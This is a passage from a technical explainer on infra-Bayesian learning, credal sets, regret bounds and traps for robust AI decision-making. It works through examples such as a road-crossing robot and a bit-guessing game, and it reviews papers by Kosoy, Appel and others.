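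One way to separate the two is to keep several nested sets and choose between them according to the stakes, as in a rule Hill defends. The sets represent how confident the agent is in different judgements, and a separate function specifies how much confidence each decision requires. For the robot's 84 test moves, the 95% Hoeffding interval of 0.602 to 0.898 lies inside the 99% interval of 0.572 to 0.928. The robot could use the narrower interval to plan deliveries and the wider one to decide whether to step in front of a lorry. The evidence determines both intervals, and the people responsible for safety choose which one to use for each decision.

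Infra-Bayesianism can also limit pessimism with a classical mixture. For example, the two-armed machine could have a weight of 0.95, and a hypothesis under which anything may happen could have a weight of 0.05. The second hypothesis adds zero to the worst-case value of both arms, so the agent still takes arm 2. The second hypothesis affects the choice only when some action would improve its worst case. If a precaution lowered the payoff by 0.01 under the first hypothesis but guaranteed a payoff of 0.5 under the second, it would be worth taking, because the weighted loss under the first is 0.0095 and the weighted gain under the second is 0.025.

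But those weights are ordinary probabilities, and somebody has to justify them. If the infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit had used a classical mixture with a weight of 0.01 on risky worlds, it would have been identical to the Bayesian agent that set off the trap in 65% of its runs.

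## Learning when no single model in the class is true

An agent that faces similar situations many times can use evidence to correct a badly chosen prior. For a Bayesian agent, this works reliably only if one of its initial models is true, and nobody can write a list of models that is sure to include the true one for a road full of drivers. Infra-Bayesian learning requires only that one of the agent's hypotheses be correct about what it describes, and that hypothesis can leave most of the world undescribed.

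### Why Bayesian guarantees need a true model

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is one of the models the learner considers. If it holds, and the learner initially gives the true model positive weight, a Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities. On AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Kosoy cites the merging-of-opinions theorem for this result and points out that a Bayesian learner has no such guarantee if all its models are wrong.

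Bengio and colleagues' guardrail also relied on the assumption that one model in the class is true. In their coin example, both theories were false and the posterior never settled. When every model is false, a posterior can also settle firmly on one of them.

Suppose the data are a long sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits are always 0, and the odd-numbered bits come from some process that the learner can't model. The learner has two models with equal prior weights:

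- Under model A, each even bit is 0 with probability 0.99 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.99.
- Under model B, every bit is a fair coin flip.

After 40 bits, all 20 even bits have been 0 and 10 of the 20 odd bits have been 1. Model A gives this sequence a probability of 0.99³⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²¹. Model B gives it a probability of 0.5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. The posterior odds are therefore about 120 million to one in favour of model B. The learner is almost certain that the next even bit is a coin flip, even though every even bit so far has been 0.

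This happens because Bayes' rule gives each model a single score for all its predictions, so model A's mistakes on the odd bits outweigh its success on the even ones. Adding a third model, in which the even bits are almost always 0 and the odd bits are coin flips, works here, but the new model still assigns probabilities to the odd bits. A learner who believes it would pay 49p for a ticket that pays £1 if a given odd bit is 1. A seller who can calculate the bits would then offer only losing tickets, and the learner would keep buying them unless another of her models described the seller.

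Kosoy argues that adding more models can't solve the problem in general. Any distribution an agent can work with takes a limited amount of computation, and so does a weighted average of such distributions. A Bayesian agent therefore starts out certain that the world can be modeled within that limit, which is false if the world contains other agents as capable as itself. The agent also can't include a complete model of itself among its models. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that an exact description of the physical world as a Markov process would need an astronomical number of states.

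*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first post in Gelb's introductory sequence, calls an environment *non-realizable* if the agent does not or cannot consider it possible at the start. Some guarantees still hold if the environment is *ergodic*, which roughly means that it settles into a stable long-run pattern. Kosoy considers ergodicity too strong an assumption for realistic cases.

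### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

In infra-Bayesian learning, each hypothesis can be a credal set. The hypothesis that all the even bits are 0 is the set

H = { P : P(every even bit is 0) = 1 },

where P is a distribution over infinite sequences of bits. The set contains every possible behaviour of the odd bits, including behaviour that no computer could reproduce. The agent has a prior over many such sets. In another set the even bits might all be 1, and in a third they might alternate.

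On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asks why a Bayesian couldn't simply average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy replies that the average would itself be a single distribution, with definite predictions for the bits that the hypothesis was supposed to leave open.

A guessing game shows how an agent can learn from such hypotheses. The agent scores a point for each bit it guesses correctly. If it knows the rule for the even bits, it gets all of them right. It can guess the odd bits by tossing a fair coin that nature can't foresee, and it gets half of them right on average. It can therefore guarantee an expected score of 0.75 per bit.

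Now suppose the agent has 1,024 candidate rules for the even bits and knows that one is correct, but not which. It can guess each even bit by majority vote among the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half the remaining rules, so the agent makes at most 10 mistakes on even bits. However the odd bits are generated, its expected score over a million bits is at least 749,990, compared with 750,000 for an agent that knew the rule from the start.

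A Bayesian could do just as well by modelling the even and odd bits separately if she knew in advance that only the even bits were predictable. Partial hypotheses are more useful when she doesn't know this, because different hypotheses can describe different parts of the sequence.

### Regret and learnability

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* extends the usual definitions of regret and learnability to such hypotheses. In an interactive task, what happens depends on the agent's policy π, so a hypothesis Λ assigns to each policy a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over complete histories. The sequence works with losses, but with a total payoff U the regret of π under Λ is

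Reg(π, Λ) = max { E̲_Λ(π′)[U] : π′ any policy } − E̲_Λ(π)[U].

The regret of a policy π under Λ is the highest expected payoff that any policy can guarantee under Λ, minus the expected payoff that π guarantees. In the guessing game, the majority vote has a regret of at most 10 points under the correct rule.

For tasks without an end, U is a weighted average of the payoffs at all steps, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is the *discount factor*. A γ close to 1 gives the distant future more weight, so early mistakes matter less. A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if one can choose a policy for each γ so that, under every hypothesis in the class, regret tends to zero as γ approaches 1.

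If the true environment belongs to a hypothesis Λ, the agent's expected payoff is at least the best guarantee under Λ minus the regret, even if the agent never identifies that environment. If the environment belongs to several hypotheses, this bound holds for each of them, so the agent does nearly as well as the best of their guarantees. Including a vacuous hypothesis that allows every environment ensures that at least one hypothesis is true, but the guarantee under the vacuous hypothesis may be worthless.

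An agent with a prior over hypotheses can minimise its average regret, which Gelb's sequence calls *infra-regret*. Regret is never negative, so the regret under a hypothesis with prior weight w is at most r/w, where r is the average regret. With a weight of 0.01 and an average regret of 0.001, it is at most 0.1. An agent that minimises infra-regret will therefore learn any learnable countable class in which every hypothesis has positive weight. This is also true of ordinary Bayesian agents and classes of exact models.

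### Traps

Many classes are not learnable because they contain *traps*, which are mistakes that the agent can't undo. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors that lock behind it. One door leads to a payoff of 1 at every later step and the other to a payoff of 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it takes the left door with probability q, its regret is 1 − q when the left door is the good one and q when the right door is, so its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. A longer future doesn't help, because the first choice determines every later payoff.

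Credal sets don't help with traps either, because an exact model is a credal set with one member. Theorems about learning therefore have to exclude them, and most do so by dividing time into rounds or episodes that each start afresh.

This restriction is serious for AI safety, where the accidents that matter most are irreversible. An agent can avoid a trap if its hypotheses already describe the danger, as they did in the trap bandit, but it can't learn about the danger by falling in.

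An opponent with a long memory does not necessarily create a trap. For example, a driver may hold a grudge and treat the robot worse after every encounter. If her behaviour always stays within the same credal set, the guarantee for the next round is unchanged, because it already holds for the worst behaviour in that set.

### Traffic lights with an unpredictable city

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves regret bounds for a repeated choice between many options, or *arms*, each with an unknown credal set over outcomes. In each round, nature can pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and its choice can depend on the whole history.

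One of her examples is a city with three roads. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes at traffic lights. Each day the agent sets the lights, then sees how many trips people made on each road. The average numbers of trips from the neighbourhood and on the crossing road are fixed but unknown. How the residents divide their trips between beach and cinema can change from day to day, depending on the weather, the films and how the lights are set.

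A hypothesis here is a pair of values for the two averages, and its credal set allows every possible split of the trips. The agent can learn the averages but never the split, which it doesn't need in order to choose well. Suppose each light has a 60-second cycle. Someone who arrives at a random time meets a red light of r seconds with probability r/60 and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the expected wait is r²/120 seconds. In the worst case, everyone from the neighbourhood takes the route with the longer wait, so the agent should give both routes the same red time. The best red time for residents depends on the averages, so the agent has to learn them to set the lights well. It is 20 seconds if the neighbourhood produces four times as many trips as the crossing road, and 30 seconds if it produces only twice as many.

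In this example, Kosoy obtains regret proportional to √N over N days, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per day then falls roughly as 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many days. In some problems where the best arm is clearly better than the next best, regret grows only logarithmically.

Her algorithm builds on *optimism*, the standard principle of choosing the arm with the best result that the data still allow. The agent loses nothing if the result is as good as hoped, and a worse result lets it rule out part of its hypothesis class.

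The theorem requires credal sets defined by equations between expected values, such as "trips to the beach and the cinema together average 0.8". With inequalities, such as "this arm pays at least 0.6 on average", Kosoy finds that even simple problems often have much worse regret. The agent usually also has to observe more than its reward, which is why it sees the trip counts. With only a few arms, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits already achieve √N regret, so the new theory matters mainly when there are very many arms.

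### Which sets shrink with data

The robot at the road shows the same difference between fixed and changing unknowns. Suppose 75% of its 8,400 moves have succeeded. If its success probability p is fixed, a 95% Hoeffding interval for p runs from 0.735 to 0.765. The upper probability of ending in the middle of the road after two moves falls to 0.39, so the robot now meets the limit of 0.4, which it did not meet after 84 trials.

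If something in the environment can change p to any value between 0.6 and 0.9 before each move, the same data show only that the *average* p so far was close to 0.75, and the next p may still be 0.6. If the change can depend on where the robot is, the upper probability stays at 0.60 whether the robot has made 8,400 moves or 8 million.

Data can contradict a set that is too narrow, but they can't show that a set is wider than necessary, since any sequence of values between 0.7 and 0.8 also lies between 0.6 and 0.9. A learning agent can therefore act as if the narrower interval is right until something contradicts it, and will have low regret if it is. A verifier can't assume this, because its certificate must also hold for the next crossing.

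Suilen and colleagues use this property of fixed unknowns to learn interval Markov decision processes whose intervals shrink with data. The agent starts with wide intervals and computes the best worst-case policy. It follows that policy, counts the transitions it observes, narrows the intervals and computes a new policy. To make the calculation easier, the verifier may still let nature choose any value in the current interval at every step. For the robot with 8,400 moves, this gives a bound of 0.397, slightly looser than the 0.39 for one fixed p but still below 0.4.

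Such a learner also makes a realizability assumption, that each transition has one true probability. Suppose p drops from 0.75 to 0.6 after the 8,400 moves because the wheels have worn. If the robot makes another 840 moves and 60% succeed, the interval for all the data together runs from 0.722 to 0.751. It is narrower than before but lies well above the current value of 0.6. A robot whose parts wear out has to discard old data or assume a limit on how fast p can change.

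Caution can also slow this kind of learning. Rarely visited states keep wide intervals, so their worst cases look bad and a robust policy tends to avoid them. The agent may then never find out that they were safe. Optimistic algorithms avoid this problem, but they deliberately try actions that might turn out badly, which is acceptable only if the environment has no traps.

*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that makes predictions but doesn't act. Its training data come from several sources, such as different cities, each with its own distribution. The learner builds a credal set from these data and then has to make predictions in a new city. If the new city's distribution belongs to the set, the theory bounds the error of the learned model. The classical bounds for a single distribution are special cases. The theory has versions with and without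 "realizability", but in this paper the word means that some available prediction rule makes no errors.

These bounds depend on the new distribution being in the set, which data from the old cities can't guarantee. One way to build the set is to add contamination to a model of each city and take all mixtures of the results. Another is to use the observed frequencies, setting the lower probability of each outcome to its smallest frequency *above zero* in any data set. Caprio and colleagues do this to avoid ignoring an outcome that somebody has observed. In one of the paper's examples, one data set has three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, while another has six 5s and two 6s. The lower probability of a 4 is therefore 1/3, even though the second data set has no 4s. This excludes the second data set's frequencies, so the credal set may fail to cover a city it was built from, and for a safety bound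 the lower probability of a 4 should be 0.

Nature has less freedom in this theory than in Kosoy's, because it picks one distribution from the set for the new city and all the new data are drawn independently from it.

### A general theory of regret

Appel and Kosoy study which classes of partial hypotheses an agent can learn. In each of T rounds, the agent takes an action and observes an outcome, and each hypothesis assigns a credal set over outcomes to every action. They call a class learnable if some algorithm keeps total regret below a constant times Tᵖ for some p less than 1, whichever hypothesis is true.

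They measure the difference between sets of distributions in one direction only:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

The distance from Ψ to Φ is zero when Ψ lies inside Φ. For example, with intervals of success probabilities, the distance from 0.7–0.8 to 0.6–0.9 is zero, but the reverse distance is positive. This asymmetry matches the fact that data can't show a set to be wider than necessary.

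The theory centres on a quantity called the *decision-estimation coefficient*. In one version, the agent has a current belief M̄ about the outcomes and chooses a distribution over actions to make the following as small as possible, for the worst hypothesis M:

(best guaranteed reward under M) − (expected reward under M̄) − c × (expected squared distance from M̄ to M).

The first two terms measure how much the agent loses if M is true. The last term measures how much its action would reveal, and c sets the weight of that information relative to the loss. A hypothesis therefore gives a large value only if the agent does badly under it and the agent's actions produce little evidence about it. Appel and Kosoy prove that the class is learnable if a related coefficient shrinks fast enough as the allowed distance shrinks and the agent can form good enough estimates. If the coefficient shrinks more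 slowly than every power of that distance, the class is not learnable. The upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, and in one case they allow it to grow as slowly as T^(1/2) or as fast as T^(3/4).

The estimates come from an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that bets against the market's odds whenever they lie outside its credal set. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A true hypothesis profits on average whenever the odds are outside its set. Since its wealth can't exceed the total, the odds can't be outside its set too often.

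For a finite list of hypotheses, the total squared error is at most ln(2 × number of hypotheses / δ) with probability 1 − δ, however many rounds there are. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 10.6. The squared error is the squared *Hellinger distance*, which for two distributions μ and ν is 1 − Σ√(μ(i)ν(i)). Suppose the market gives an action a 0.75 chance of success, while the chance under the true hypothesis is at least 0.9. The squared error is then at least about 0.02, so if the agent keeps taking that action, the market's estimate can be this far off in at most about 520 rounds.

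The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, who bets that rewards will be lower than the odds imply. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the market's prediction stays at 0.9. That prediction lies inside the credal set, so the bettor representing the true hypothesis has no reason to bet against it. Without the pessimistic bettor, the agent could keep overestimating its reward indefinitely.

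The table shows the main bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. For bandits, Z is the number of unknown parameters and W the number of equations that define each credal set. For the other rows, H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of rounds or episodes.

| Setting | Total regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear imprecise bandits, Kosoy | Z²√(WT), times factors for the sets' shape | Not studied |
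| The same bandits, Appel and Kosoy | Z√(WT), times the same factors | Not studied |
| Episodic robust Markov decision processes, Appel and Kosoy | H√(S³AT) | Not efficient |
| Games in which the agent sees its opponent's actions, earlier work | √(H³S³A³B³T), where B is the number of opponent's actions | Polynomial time |

The result for robust Markov decision processes covers every such process of a given size whose expected total reward, in the worst case, is at most 1. The agent doesn't know the credal sets in advance. In the proof, Appel and Kosoy replace each process with a much cruder hypothesis. For every state and time step, this hypothesis specifies one recommended action and a minimum for the expected reward plus the value of the next state when the agent takes that action. It places no constraints on the effects of other actions. An agent with low regret under the crude hypothesis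 also has low regret under the original one, so it can act well without learning most of the environment.

An earlier algorithm had a regret of H²(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound is lower when T is large, but part of the difference comes from the scale of the rewards. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only once T exceeds S⁷A. That is 4,374 crossings for the robot, with three states and perhaps two actions, and 40 million episodes for a problem with 10 states and 4 actions. If each crossing lasts two steps, the new bound puts the robot's average regret below 0.1 only after about 21,600 crossings.

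Computation is the larger obstacle. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret proportional to √T for robust Markov decision processes. The polynomial-time algorithm in the last row requires observing the opponent's actions. In this setting, the agent would have to observe which distribution nature picked, but it normally sees only the outcome.

### Whether the guarantees are worth having

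Matolcsi's *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* questions whether the guarantees are strong enough to matter and whether useful partial hypotheses exist.

An agent can have zero regret in the infra-Bayesian sense and still do much worse than it could. In the guessing game, suppose the odd bits are all 1. An agent whose hypotheses cover only the even bits can keep guessing the odd bits by coin toss forever. It scores an average of 0.75 per bit with zero regret, while an agent that noticed the pattern would score 1. Similarly, a robot that believes drivers may do anything can wait at the kerb for years with zero regret, even if every driver stops for it.

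Appel and Kosoy's answer is that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis in its class gets about as much reward as the best guarantee from any hypothesis that is true of its environment. If the class includes "all the odd bits are 1" and this is true, the agent will learn to use that too. Appel and Kosoy don't use the more demanding comparison with the best action in hindsight because, in some robust Markov decision processes, regret by that measure grows exponentially with episode length, whatever the algorithm.

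This answer works only if the class is rich enough. Adding hypotheses requires little extra data, since going from 1,000 to a million raises the bound on the market's total error only from 10.6 to 17.5. But the market has to track every bettor, so a thousand times as many hypotheses takes roughly a thousand times as much computation. A class large enough to answer the objection may therefore need too much computation to be usable.

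Appel and Kosoy give a household robot as an example of how a partial hypothesis could be useful. Fixed distributions describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, and credal sets describe the people around it. Appel and Kosoy expect such models to be much easier to specify and learn than a full description of the house. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how an agent can merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones, treat the detail as Knightian uncertainty, and still have a guarantee that holds for the detailed process. The model of the drone in turbulence is a practical example of the same idea. It did not specify the drone's exact position within each region, but it still supported a useful bound.

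These examples show that engineers can write useful partial hypotheses for physical systems. The regret theorems assume the hypothesis class is given, so they don't show how an agent would find such hypotheses by itself. A partial hypothesis helps only if the reward depends on the part it describes. If the guessing game awarded points only for the odd bits, knowing the rule for the even bits would not help.

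For people, the obvious candidates are physical limits, such as "no car on this road exceeds 20 metres per second". A robot could include this limit in its class and act on it until a car exceeded it. But that car might hit the robot, and the theorems don't cover such mistakes.
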